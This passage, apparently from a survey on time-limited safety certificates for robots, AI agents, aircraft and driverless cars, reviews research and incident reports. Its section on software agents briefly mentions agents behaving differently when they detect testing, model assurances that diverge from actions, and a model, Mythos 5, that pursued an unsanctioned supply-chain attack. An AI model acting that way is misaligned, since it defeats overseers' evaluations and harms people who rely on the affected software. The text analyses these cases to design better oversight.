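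Live evidence can also change the limits of the operating envelope. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use current conditions such as light, rain and fog to estimate how far to trust a self-parking car's object detector. They also use simulated drives to learn where to set the limits for those conditions. Some of the learned rules conflict. One excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another, with the same limits on light, fog and sun angle, allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. A person should review such rules before a certificate relies on them.

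### How people respond to a robot's statement

A certificate affects safety only if the relying party acts on it sensibly. Several experiments on this question build on Brett Israelsen's work on machine self-confidence, which divides a robot's competence into five factors: how well it has interpreted the task, how accurately it models the world, how well it plans, what outcome it predicts, and how it has done on similar tasks.

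In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested a robot's statements about its predicted outcome with 155 people recruited online. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal and could let it drive itself, steer it by hand or abandon the task. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could push the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants saw only the area near the robot and the parts of the grid it had already explored.

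Before some of the tasks, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal as very bad, bad, fair, good or very good. For one group of participants, the report was based on 100 simulated attempts at that task. For another, the software picked it at random, to imitate a robot that assesses itself inaccurately. Nobody told the participants which kind of report they were getting.

Tasks with informed reports ended in significantly fewer failures than tasks without reports, with a moderate effect size. Participants also gave up more often when a report was present. Under the payment scheme, they lost 5 points for a failure and 3 for giving up, so giving up was the better choice when the chance of failure exceeded 60%, ignoring the small deduction for steering by hand. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from participants attempting fewer tasks that were likely to fail, which is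 also one of the purposes of a safety certificate.

To measure reliance, the researchers compared the number of moves made by the robot and by the person:

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{person}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{person}}}$$

The result is 1 if the robot made every move and −1 if the person did. Participants took significantly more control when the report was bad or very bad than when it was good or very good, although some still let the robot drive itself after a bad report.

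Participants also tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. This is the most important finding for certificates, because it suggests that people will rely on a false one much as they would on a true one. But a few short tasks gave participants little chance to learn to question the report, and operators who work with the same robot for months may become more sceptical.

Informed reports raised participants' ratings of their trust in the robot only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. The robot's driving had a much larger effect, of about one standard deviation. Participants acted on the reports without saying they trusted the robot much more, so a survey of operators' trust would be a poor way to find out whether they use certificates correctly.

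### When the statement changes mid-task

An assessment made before a task starts can quickly go out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) let a simulated robot revise its assessment during the task. At every step, the robot compares what it sees with what it predicted by computing a "surprise index", the total probability of the outcomes less likely than the one observed. If the index falls below 0.05, the robot simulates the rest of the task again and issues a new assessment. Suppose it expects to see no craters with probability 0.60, one with 0.30, two with 0.07 and three with 0.03. Seeing one crater gives an index of 0.10, so the assessment stands, but seeing two gives 0.03 and triggers a new one.

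The robot had to deliver cargo to one of three places while avoiding craters and dust, and made 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles did not move, revising the assessment made no difference. When they moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge, it made significantly more deliveries if it reassessed and could choose a new destination than if it relied on its first assessment. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished, so the same method could support both narrowing and renewing a certificate. No people took part in either experiment.

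*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* reports tests with a real wheeled robot and a simulated one. The real robot drove about 4 metres across a laboratory, 20 times under each condition. Its predictions matched its observations significantly less well when it met sandbags or a cardboard box without prior information about them than when it had prior information about the sandbags. The tests were easier than fieldwork would be because cameras tracked the robot's position precisely and the obstacles carried tags it could read.

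In the simulations, comparing an observation with its prediction took 0.003 seconds on average, while a full reassessment took 46 seconds. The task was to reach the goal within 60 seconds of driving time, not counting time spent on reassessment, but a moving robot could not ignore that time. A more sensitive trigger made the assessments more accurate, but the robot then spent more of its time computing them.

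The quick comparison could suspend an expiring certificate at once, and the slow reassessment could determine whether to renew it. The robot would need a safe way to wait for the reassessment.

The researchers showed the revised statements to a person only in a demonstration. When an obstacle appeared in the robot's path, the supervisor was to steer around it and then hand control back. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew the system far better than an ordinary operator would. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how quickly other people would notice a downgrade mid-task, or whether they would take control in time.

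## Prototype certificates for AI agents that act through software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or placing an order, and carries them out through software tools. Its decisions can have lasting effects within milliseconds, so a supervisor often has no time to notice a downgrade and take over.

The agent's runtime state includes the versions of its model and tools, its prompt (its standing instructions) and its memory. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, also counts learned skills and the "harness", the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. The operating envelope includes the quality of the data the agent reads, the permissions it holds and the health of the outside services it depends on.

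Suppose an agent keeps a company's database running. If the main copy fails, the agent can promote a standby copy to replace it. The agent's state changes when someone installs a new model or when the agent writes a lesson into its memory. Its envelope changes when the standby falls behind the main copy, an administrator withdraws a permission or the monitoring service goes down.

Unlike most of the machines in earlier sections, this agent can change its own state just by working. Its surroundings also have no equivalent of a maximum closing speed to limit how fast they change. A complete standby copy can fall thousands of records behind within a second, so the issuer cannot calculate an expiry time from the laws of motion.

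### Autonomy certificates from an outside body

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. The paper defines five levels according to the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request |
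| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is blocked or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

To obtain a certificate, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. It runs its own private tests, then issues the certificate or asks for changes. The relying parties are other developers and agents, who can read the certificate before they work with the agent.

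This certificate has no expiry date. It lasts until the agent's specification or environment changes, when the developer must submit an updated agent and autonomy case. Adding a tool that can alter a database would require renewal, as would moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Feng and colleagues expect renewal to be faster for minor updates. The rule is sensible for a new model or tool, but an agent that writes to its own memory may change many times a day, and the issuer would have to decide which of those changes require renewal.

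The proposed test starts with the agent working alone on a set of tasks. If it misses a chosen success rate, a user gives it more help in each later round until it reaches that rate, and the kind of help it needed determines its autonomy level. This works well for an agent that stops and asks when it should, but less well for one that never asks and often fails. The test might place the second agent at a low level or at none because it misses the success rate when working alone, although in practice it acts with full autonomy.

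An autonomy certificate is also weaker than a safety certificate, since an agent that consults its user can still do harm if the user gives bad advice. Feng and colleagues suggest using the autonomy case as part of a safety case, for example to argue that the agent will consult someone before it acts in a high-stakes setting.

### A certificate for a single request

An autonomy certificate might last for months, but *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes one that covers only what a user has just asked for. For example, an organisation might let its agent read and export records. If a user asks for a summary of this month's entries, the certificate covers reading and summarising those entries, and the system hides the export tool from the agent. A certificate can narrow the organisation's standing permissions but never widen them.

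The expiry field holds a "time or turn boundary", where a turn is one step in the conversation. Counting turns makes sense because an agent's plan can drift from the original request as a conversation grows. But the count does not measure how much the outside world has changed, since an hour can pass without a turn if the user steps away. It would be safer to set both limits and have the certificate expire at whichever comes first.

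Some tasks need more than one certificate. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user approves, the first certificate covers only finding and showing. The system issues the second after the user picks a record. The design also ties each certificate to the current versions of the organisation's policy and tool list, though the reference software does not yet do this.

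Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials in which language models worked through invented tasks. The full system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted unsafe proposals as drafts at rates of 9% to 27%. They conclude that the main remaining weakness is imprecise certificates. A certificate can be unexpired, unrevoked and within the organisation's policy, and still permit more than the user asked for.

### Expiry from the age of the evidence

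The database agent may have permission to promote the standby without having evidence that it is safe to do so now. In *Cognitive Admission Control*, He and Yu (2026) separate permission from evidence of safety. A policy lists the conditions that the agent must show to be true before a consequential action. For each condition, it specifies which kinds of evidence count and how old the evidence may be. Software that the agent cannot alter then classifies each condition as satisfied, violated or unknown. A violated condition leads to refusal, and an unknown one leads to a request for the missing evidence.

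If every condition is satisfied, the software issues a certificate for that one action, much as Certified Control does for a car. The certificate works only once, and a gateway checks it again just before the action. Its expiry time must satisfy

$$t_{\text{expiry}} \leq \min\big(t_{\text{evidence}},\; t_{\text{policy}},\; t_{\text{authorization}},\; t_{\text{capability}}\big)$$

$$t_{\text{evidence}} = \min_i\,(t_i + \Delta_i)$$

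Here $t_i$ is the time of observation $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the maximum age the policy allows for it. The other three limits are when the policy, the agent's authorization and its technical means of access expire. The certificate must expire no later than the earliest of these limits.

Suppose the agent asks to promote the standby at exactly noon and supports the request with three observations. The two-second limit in the table comes from an example policy in the paper, and the other figures are invented.

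| Observation | Age at noon | Maximum age | Runs out at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standby has every record | 0.8 seconds | 2 seconds | 12:00:01.2 |
| The old main copy can no longer accept changes | 12 seconds | 30 seconds | 12:00:18 |
| The plan for undoing the change works | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 12:01:00 |

The certificate can last at most 1.2 seconds. The newest observation sets this limit and the oldest has the most time left, so repeating the nine-minute-old check would not extend the certificate. A new reading of the standby just before issue would extend it to 2 seconds. If the computers' clocks might differ by 0.3 seconds, the issuer must subtract that, leaving 0.9 of the original 1.2 seconds. Checking the evidence uses little of this time. The whole local procedure, excluding evidence collection, took a median of about 25 milliseconds with eight conditions on a laptop-class machine.

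The same rule would have corrected the inspection robot's certificate in the first section. If a thruster test is valid for 60 minutes, a test at 09:20 supports a certificate until 10:20, not 11:00.

People still have to choose the maximum ages, and He and Yu present their two-second limit as an illustration, not a tested optimum. The order of the observations can matter more than their age. While the old main copy still accepts changes, the statement "the standby has every record" may become false within a millisecond. Once the old copy is closed to changes, no new records can arrive, so a later reading should stay true for as long as the copy stays closed. In the table, the agent confirmed the closure 11.2 seconds before it read the standby. A policy that considered this order could justify a limit longer than two seconds for the standby reading.

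### What 2,730 trials tested

He and Yu tested their software on a simulated database in 13 situations, such as a standby that has fallen behind or a permission that an administrator withdraws at the last moment. They compared seven controllers: the full system, four versions that each lacked one mechanism, and two simpler alternatives. They ran each controller 30 times in each situation, with different names and numbers, for 2,730 trials in total. A separate part of the test program recorded whether each action did harm, regardless of what the controller reported.

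| Controller | Trials | Actions attempted | Completed without harm | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks permission only | 390 | 390 | 180 | 180 |
| Also rereads conditions just before acting | 390 | 180 | 120 | 30 |
| Full certificate system | 390 | 150 | 120 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the simpler controller, which issued no certificates, completed as many actions as the full system. But it also took 30 harmful actions, all in one situation where three sources approved the action but shared a hidden fault. The full system counts how many separate faults it would take to produce a false approval, and the policy required at least two. It refused in this situation because one fault could make all three sources fail.

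Adding sources does not always raise that count. If any two approvals are enough and two of the sources share a fault, those two can still approve a false claim, no matter how many independent sources are added. The system relies on people to declare shared faults, so it would not have detected on its own that weed had clogged all three of the robot's current meters.

The system refused all 30 requests when the promotion would have been safe but the evidence was unavailable. When the evidence was missing at first but could be obtained, the system asked for it and completed all 30 requests. The version that could not ask for evidence completed none of them.

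He and Yu say that the results do not establish a failure rate in real use, a general advantage over a competent live check, or anything about language models, since none was used. They built the situations around the mechanisms they wanted to test. The full system caused no harm in 390 trials, but these were 13 chosen situations repeated 30 times each, not independent samples of real work. The trials therefore don't support even the modest bound that the 3/T rule would otherwise give, a harm rate below about 0.8% per request with 95% confidence. They are good evidence that each mechanism works when the situation it was designed for arises.

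### What a signature proves

In He and Yu's design, each source signs its observations. The signature shows where an observation came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. The same applies to the signed lidar readings in Certified Control.

In one of the 13 situations, the agent presented a properly signed report that the standby had every record, although much of the data was missing. The full system refused the report because it came from a check of the software's design, while the policy required a live reading from the database. A version that accepted any kind of evidence went ahead and did harm in all 30 trials. However, the full system never detected that the report was false, and the same false statement would have satisfied the condition if the correct monitoring service had signed it. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) lists signed false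 evidence from compromised sources as a risk that their earlier design leaves open.

As with robots, a single fault can corrupt both an AI agent's conduct and its assurance that it will act safely. A language model's answer to a question about an action can also differ from what it does when it has the chance to act, because the two are separate outputs. Signing the assurance would prove only that the agent had made it. Agents can also act in ways that nobody approved. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined why the model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which is an attack on software that other people rely on.

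He and Yu therefore let the agent collect evidence and suggest checks, but not decide that a condition is satisfied. The agent's stated confidence counts only if the policy explicitly justifies using it. An issuer could still reasonably act on an agent's doubts, just as a regulator could let a robot restrict itself.

Records of what the agent has done are stronger evidence than its promises, but they can mislead too. Shajari points out that an agent able to tell a test from real operation may behave differently in each. Its test results could then overstate how well it will behave, even if they are authentic, recent and from the right conditions. Shajari's model does not yet account for this.

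### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

An honest, recent test report can also concern a situation that no longer exists. Shajari therefore requires two things of each piece of evidence $e$ before it can support a claim at time $t$:

$$\text{Valid}(e, t) \;\land\; \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

Validity concerns the evidence itself, such as whether it is authentic and unexpired. Applicability concerns whether the present state and conditions, $X_t$, match those under which the evidence can support the claim. For example, a report on a trading agent's performance in calm markets remains true during a market panic, but it no longer justifies letting the agent trade.

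Shajari tested this case with a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The agent's owner had set an absolute ceiling of $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed $10,000 based on the available evidence. The market then moved from conditions the evaluation had covered to unfamiliar ones, and later returned. The model, prompt, tools and credentials stayed the same throughout.

| Market | Evaluation report | Largest order | Live trading | Version of the permission |
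|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Valid and applicable | $10,000 | Allowed | 1 |
| Unfamiliar | Valid, not applicable | $1,000 | Not allowed; the agent may only propose simulated orders | 2 |
| Familiar again | Valid and applicable | $10,000 | Allowed | 3 |

The second row is a clear case of narrowing. An age limit alone would not have triggered it, since the report might have been only a week old, with months left before it expired. The third row amounts to renewal, based on a new reading of the market rather than a new evaluation of the agent. That is reasonable if the agent still matches the report's description. An agent with a memory might have learned something from the panic, so the issuer should check the agent's state as well as the market before restoring the permission.

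In another test, two policies received the same evidence of what the evaluation no longer covered after the market changed. The cautious one cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the other set it at $5,000 and let live trading continue. What the agent could still do therefore depended on people's tolerance for risk.

Learning can make evidence about an agent out of date in the same way. If an evaluation covers version 17 of an agent's harness, and the agent then revises its own memory and order-handling skill to produce version 18, the evaluation is still accurate for version 17 but may not apply to version 18. Shajari describes three possible responses: suspend the important permissions until someone tests version 18, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep them all if the original tests explicitly covered this kind of change. The first is the safest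 but could leave a fast-learning agent without its important permissions most of the time. In the experiments, replacing the model reduced the agent's permissions, but none of the experiments included an agent that learns as it works.

### Revoking old permissions with a version number

Changing the agent's limit does not by itself stop an order that the system has already approved. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order, which then waits in a queue. The approval carries the version number of the permission in force, 41, which Shajari calls its "epoch". Before the order goes out, the market changes, the limit falls and the permission's number advances to 42. A gateway in front of the broker compares the two numbers and rejects the order because they differ.

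Suppose that order was for $8,000 and the market then calms down. The $10,000 limit returns under number 43. The old approval carries number 41, so the gateway still rejects it, and the agent must request a new one. This is the right result, because a revoked certificate should not become valid again when conditions improve.

The number advances only when the agent's permissions change. In one test, Shajari changed the colour theme of a dashboard, and existing approvals stayed usable. But a single number covers all of an agent's permissions, so lowering the limit on share orders would also cancel an approval for something unrelated. Separate numbers for separate kinds of action, which the prototype lacks, would avoid this but require more bookkeeping. The prototype also lacks a number that could cover changes affecting one approval but not the agent's general permissions, such as a compliance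 officer withdrawing consent to one order.

Version numbers and time limits protect against different failures. Changing a version number can cancel thousands of approvals at once, without anyone having to find them, but only after the system has detected and processed a change. If the market monitor fails, the number stays at 41, and only a time limit can stop the old approvals. He and Yu's earlier design uses both. The component that carries out actions rejects any certificate that is outside its validity period or has an outdated revocation number.

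In Shajari's test, the gateway rejected an outdated approval before any call reached the simulated broker. With a real broker, the number could still change after the gateway's check but before the broker irrevocably accepts the order. Preventing this requires the broker's system to take part in the check. The experiments cover one kind of work with a declared list of dependencies, so they do not show how often the system would miss a change in an unlisted dependency.

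### New threats to an unchanged product

Attackers' abilities are also part of an agent's surroundings. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) is about the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027. Under the Act, products must go on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Manufacturers assess this when the product goes on sale, and again only after a substantial modification.

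Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI tools for finding security flaws undermine this arrangement. A week after the assessment, such a tool may find a previously unknown flaw, at a cost of around $100 per attempt. The product hasn't changed, and the certificate is still true of the day of the assessment, but it is no longer a good guide to whether the product is secure. It lacks what Mayoral-Vilches calls "landscape validity", which requires the security that a certificate describes to remain a good approximation for as long as people rely on it.

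The paper cites an analysis of 3,549 flaws with working attacks. The median time from disclosure to attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and to zero in 2025. These figures suggest that an annual or even monthly reassessment would often come too late for the flaws that matter most. They do not mean that attackers exploit most flaws on the first day, because the analysis leaves out flaws that have no working attack.

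The argument is stronger against treating the initial assessment as lasting proof of security than against the law as a whole, which also requires manufacturers to handle flaws and supply updates throughout a support period. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of AI security tools the paper recommends. That is a reason for some caution about the claim that only continuous, AI-run defence is enough.

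In an expiring certificate, "no known exploitable flaws" is an assumption about the outside world, which the issuer can monitor by following public reports of new flaws. If a report is relevant, the issuer should revoke or narrow the certificate, just as it should after a thruster fails. Frequent renewal would help against flaws that are still secret only if the issuer searched for flaws again each time, with tools about as good as the attackers'.

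## What time-limited permissions have done in aviation and on public roads

Airlines have used expiring permissions for decades. An airliner often has something broken, and grounding it for every fault would cancel many safe flights. The United States therefore adopted the minimum equipment list for its airlines in 1953. The list names the equipment that may be out of order, the conditions for flying without it and the time allowed for repair.

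The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains the legal reasoning. Everything installed on an aircraft must normally work, because the aircraft's approval depends on it matching an approved design. An approved list of permitted faults counts as a change to that design, so an aircraft with a listed fault can fly legally without a new certification. Anything that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must work. The list leaves out parts that every flight obviously needs, such as wings and engines.

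Many permissions also narrow the operating envelope. An aircraft with broken de-icing equipment may fly where there is no ice, and one with a broken landing light may fly by day.

People issue these permissions and decide how long a fault may remain, although the aircraft's computers may supply evidence of it. The manufacturer drafts a master list for each type of aircraft, and the regulator approves it. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter but not looser. In Britain, under the CAA's *ORO.MLR.105 Minimum equipment list*, the regulator must approve the airline's list and every amendment. When something breaks, the airline records the fault and either repairs it or defers the repair under the list. The crew must then accept the aircraft before it flies.

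### How long a fault may remain

American and European lists sort faults into four categories. Category B faults need repair within 3 days, category C within 10 and category D within 120. Each category A entry has its own limit.

The day somebody records the fault does not count. If a mechanic records a category B fault at 8 a.m. on Monday, the permission lasts until the end of Thursday, which is 88 hours. A three-day permission can therefore last from 72 to 96 hours, depending on when the fault is recorded.

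Whether a repair interval is safe depends on what could fail next. Suppose the broken item has one backup, which fails on average once in 10,000 flying hours, and the aircraft flies 12 hours a day. The chance that the backup fails before the repair is about 0.4% over 3 days, 1.2% over 10 days and 13% over 120 days. The 120-day interval would therefore suit only equipment that the aircraft can fly safely without, even if the backup also fails.

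The European regulator, EASA, publishes a model introduction for master lists that lets a national authority extend a category B, C or D interval once, if the assessment of the list allowed for this. Unlike renewal as defined for expiring certificates, such an extension requires no fresh evidence about the aircraft. It is reasonable only because the original assessment already covered the longer period.

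The model text also describes two weaknesses. First, a master list is unlikely to cover every combination of faults, so the airline has to consider how several faults might interact. An aircraft could comply with each of five entries and still be unsafe with all five faults together. Second, nobody has to verify that required equipment works, because the rules treat an item as working unless someone has reported or knows of a fault. In a certificate, this would be an unmonitored assumption about nearly every part of the aircraft.

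### Flying hours for engine controls

Calendar days are a crude measure of exposure because one aircraft may fly three times as much as another in the same week. For electronic engine controls, regulators count flying hours instead, using a method called time-limited dispatch.

The computers that regulate the fuel supply to a jet engine usually have two channels. The engine can keep running normally after one channel loses a sensor, but it has less protection against the next failure. Engineers classify each fault by whether the aircraft must stay on the ground, may fly for a short period (typically 125 flying hours) or may fly for a longer one (typically 250).

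The calculation uses the rate at which engines lose thrust control, meaning that the pilot can no longer set the power properly. A common target is an average of 10 such events per million engine hours. European engine rules require the average over fault-free operation and all permitted faulty states, weighted by the time spent in each, to meet the target for a fault-free control. For one kind of fault, the average is

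$$\frac{M\lambda_0 + T\lambda_1}{M + T}$$

where $M$ is the average time before the fault appears, $T$ is the time until repair, and $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ are the rates of lost thrust control without and with the fault.

Suppose the rate is 8 per million hours without the fault and 100 with it, and the fault appears after 5,000 hours on average. The average rate stays at or below 10 per million hours if mechanics repair the fault within 111 hours. If the fault appeared twice as often, they would have only 56 hours. The permitted time therefore depends on how common the fault is as well as how dangerous it is.

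The average can mislead anyone relying on one particular engine. During those 111 hours, the engine loses thrust control at ten times the target rate, which gives it about a 1.1% chance of losing control at least once. This may be tolerable, because an airliner can land safely after losing one engine. The European rules also limit the danger of any single state by forbidding flight with a fault if one further failure in the control could have a hazardous effect.

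This is probably the closest existing practice to the risk budgets proposed for robots. It works because engineers have studied a fixed set of faults in equipment with a long service record. It also depends on the control reporting its faults correctly, and two incidents in 2005 show how such reports can go wrong.

### The A340 with fuel in the wrong tanks

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London with 311 people on board when one of its four engines stopped. A few minutes later a second engine began to lose power. The tanks feeding both engines were empty, although the aircraft still carried more than 25,000 kilograms of fuel. This account comes from the British investigation report, *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007).

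Each engine drew fuel from its own tank in the wing. Two computers could refill these from tanks in the centre, outer wings and tail, but only one, the "master", controlled the pumps and valves at any time. Each computer continuously graded its own health from 0 (best) to 7 (worst), and the healthier one became the master.

About three hours after take-off, the master computer's commands stopped reaching the pumps and valves, although it still calculated correctly which valves should open. The other computer should have taken over but did not. Barnett thinks the most likely reason is that the other computer had given itself a worse grade because of earlier faults. The investigators could not recover the grades.

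The grading scale makes this explanation plausible. A computer whose whole output section had failed, leaving it unable to command anything, was at level 4. A known software error could put a computer at level 5 just because a fuel-tank temperature sensor was faulty. When the manufacturer set the standby computer to level 5 on a test bench and disabled the master's outputs, the master stayed in control.

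The crew received no warning for almost eight hours. The master fuel computer's links to the warning system had probably failed as well. The units that passed readings from the tank probes to the fuel computers could also send a backup low-fuel signal, but the warning system used it only if both fuel computers had failed, and one was still sending data. The pilots looked at the fuel display six times, never for more than about 12 seconds. The total was correct, so they would have had to compare individual tanks over time to notice the problem.

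When the second engine faltered, the captain opened valves that let the engines share fuel, and the engine recovered. The pilots then transferred fuel manually. This worked, but the display did not show the usual arrows, because those also depended on the master. Unsure how much fuel they could use, the pilots diverted to Amsterdam and landed on three engines. No one was injured.

According to Rushby, both computers met the minimum requirements for flight despite their known faults, so a certificate based on those requirements could have been valid throughout. The grades measured internal faults, but the engines needed fuel to be transferred, so a certificate should depend on a check that the transfer is happening. Seven minutes after the last automatic transfer, one engine's tank fell below the level at which the system should have refilled it. A monitor that compared the tank levels independently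 of both computers could have alerted the crew then.

The grades also only ranked the computers against each other. The healthier of two faulty computers may still be unfit, so a certificate needs a minimum standard as well as a ranking. Barnett recommended that no computer with a detected output failure should be the master, and that the low-fuel signal should always trigger a warning. Airbus developed changes to do both.

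### Why nobody worried about the fuel computers

Fault messages from these computers were so common that crews had stopped treating them as important. In the three months before the incident, they appeared on 39% of the airline's flights with this type of aircraft. Many appeared because the clocks of two processors in the same computer had drifted apart. The airline told its pilots they did not have to record an isolated fault if one reset cleared it.

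Switching a computer off for more than half a second cleared its stored faults and returned its health grade to 0. The crew reset both computers successfully before leaving Hong Kong, but one failed again shortly after take-off, and another reset during the flight did not work.

A reset like this is a dangerous way to renew an expiring certificate. It clears the computer's record although nobody has repaired anything, and an intermittent fault can easily go undetected in the next self-test. An issuer should keep the fault history outside the computer and count repeated resets as evidence against it. The false alarms also did harm by making a real failure look routine.

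### The 777 that reused a broken sensor

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched up. Its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and its instruments indicated that it was close to flying both too fast and too slowly. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

The cause was a unit that measured the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers. Rushby's short account has the unit restarting when two accelerometers were already faulty. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the Australian investigation report, gives a longer sequence:

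1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began to give falsely high readings. The unit stopped using it and stored a record of the fault.
2. Whenever the unit was switched on after that, its software neglected to check the stored record. This had no visible effect for four years.
3. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed during the flight. The software correctly excluded it but started using accelerometer 5 again, and false readings reached the flight controls about a second before the crew noticed anything.

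The first pitching movement was less severe because the aircraft compared these readings with those of a separate backup unit. Boeing had concluded during development that this comparison was unnecessary but had kept it.

The unit contained spare parts so that airlines could postpone repairs. One failed accelerometer produced only a maintenance message, which set no deadline. A three-day deadline began when the unit sent the crew a more serious "status message", which happened only when the second accelerometer failed. The aircraft was therefore allowed to fly with the first fault for more than four years, and the three-day deadline began at about the moment it went out of control. Boeing told the investigators that airlines decided whether to replace a unit after a maintenance message "on an economic basis, not a safety basis".

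By then the unit had also lost a processor and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. The maintenance computer would have shown the same code for three failed parts as for one. A certificate should list each fault and start a separate timer for it, since a single "degraded but acceptable" status can hide a steady loss of protection.

Adding accelerometers would not have solved the problem, because the unit had already identified the faulty one and then failed to use that information. Certification tests had not covered this combination of a high reading, a restart and a second failure, and experience had not revealed it. Four other units of the same type had each had two accelerometers fail without any reported false output. But most accelerometers fail by reading zero, so those cases were weak evidence of how a unit would behave when one failed high.

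The response shows how people can narrow and revoke permissions across a whole fleet. Eight days after the incident, Boeing advised airlines not to fly with the backup unit out of order, which the master list had allowed. On 29 August the FAA ordered every operator to return to an older version of the software, in which other functions had suppressed the error. Engineers later corrected the error in a new version.

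### How driverless cars leave their operating envelope

A driverless car has to notice within seconds that its permitted conditions are ending. It can use a map and satellite positioning to recognize that it is approaching the edge of its service area. Its cameras and lidar can detect fog or heavy rain, partly because their view gets worse. Other changes, such as a police officer closing a street, happen without warning. The car may also miss changes it has no sensor to detect.

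The fallback depends on whether anyone can take over. For cars with a driver, United Nations Regulation 157 covers systems that keep the car in its lane on motorways. The system must prompt the driver to take over and normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping the car. It should then brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking. The system therefore needs the location of a fixed boundary more than half a kilometre ahead. A map can easily provide this, but the boundary may be beyond the range of the car's sensors.

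A driverless car has to reach a safe stop by itself. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires it to recognise its operating limits and respond when conditions fall outside them. After an emergency stop, it may set off again only when its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. This resembles renewing a certificate on fresh evidence. In California, a manufacturer must certify that its driverless cars cannot drive themselves outside the areas it has declared.

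These rules require the car to check its conditions continuously, but they do not give an individual car a permission with an expiry time. They also mainly address whether one car can stop safely, and do not settle what happens when hundreds stop at once.

### When a whole fleet stops together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm its decision. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a burst of these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended the service, directed its cars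 to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in groups. It later changed the software to give cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals with less hesitation.

Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose a company has 500 cars and five remote workers, who can each answer 120 requests an hour, or 600 in total. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every ten hours, so the workers get 50 requests an hour and cars hardly wait. In a power cut, each car asks after every 12 minutes of driving.

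The workers can now release only 600 cars an hour, and each car, following a cautious rule, drives for 12 minutes before it stops again. On average, 120 cars are therefore moving, while the other 380, about three quarters of the fleet, stand in the road for about 38 minutes each.

A single stopped car is usually a small hazard because other drivers can go round it, but hundreds can block junctions and delay ambulances, often during the emergency that stopped them. They also compete for the same safe places to pull over. A safety case that assumes cars stop independently of one another would badly underestimate this risk.

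Lost communications can have the same effect. In August 2023, about ten driverless taxis operated by Cruise stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed an overloaded wireless network during a music festival. If cars needed a new certificate from a distant issuer every 30 seconds, an outage would stop the entire fleet within that time. If certificates lasted ten minutes and their expiry times were evenly spread, about 25 cars in a fleet of 500 would stop every 30 seconds. The operator would have some time to clear the roads, but the last cars to stop would be relying on evidence nearly ten minutes old.

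Spreading out the expiry times doesn't help when one event, such as a power cut, could make every certificate false at once. The issuer can then narrow the certificates instead of revoking them, for example by letting each car finish crossing the junction and drive slowly to a parking place. Engineers would need evidence beforehand that the cars can do this when the traffic lights are out and no remote help is available. A fail-safe manoeuvre planned for one car shows that it can avoid a collision, but not that a hundred cars will all find parking places.

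### What the records leave out

Operating records can reveal failures nobody imagined and show how often a known fault occurs. The A340 investigators learned more from the airline's database of automatic reports than from the pilots' log, because pilots didn't have to record every reset.

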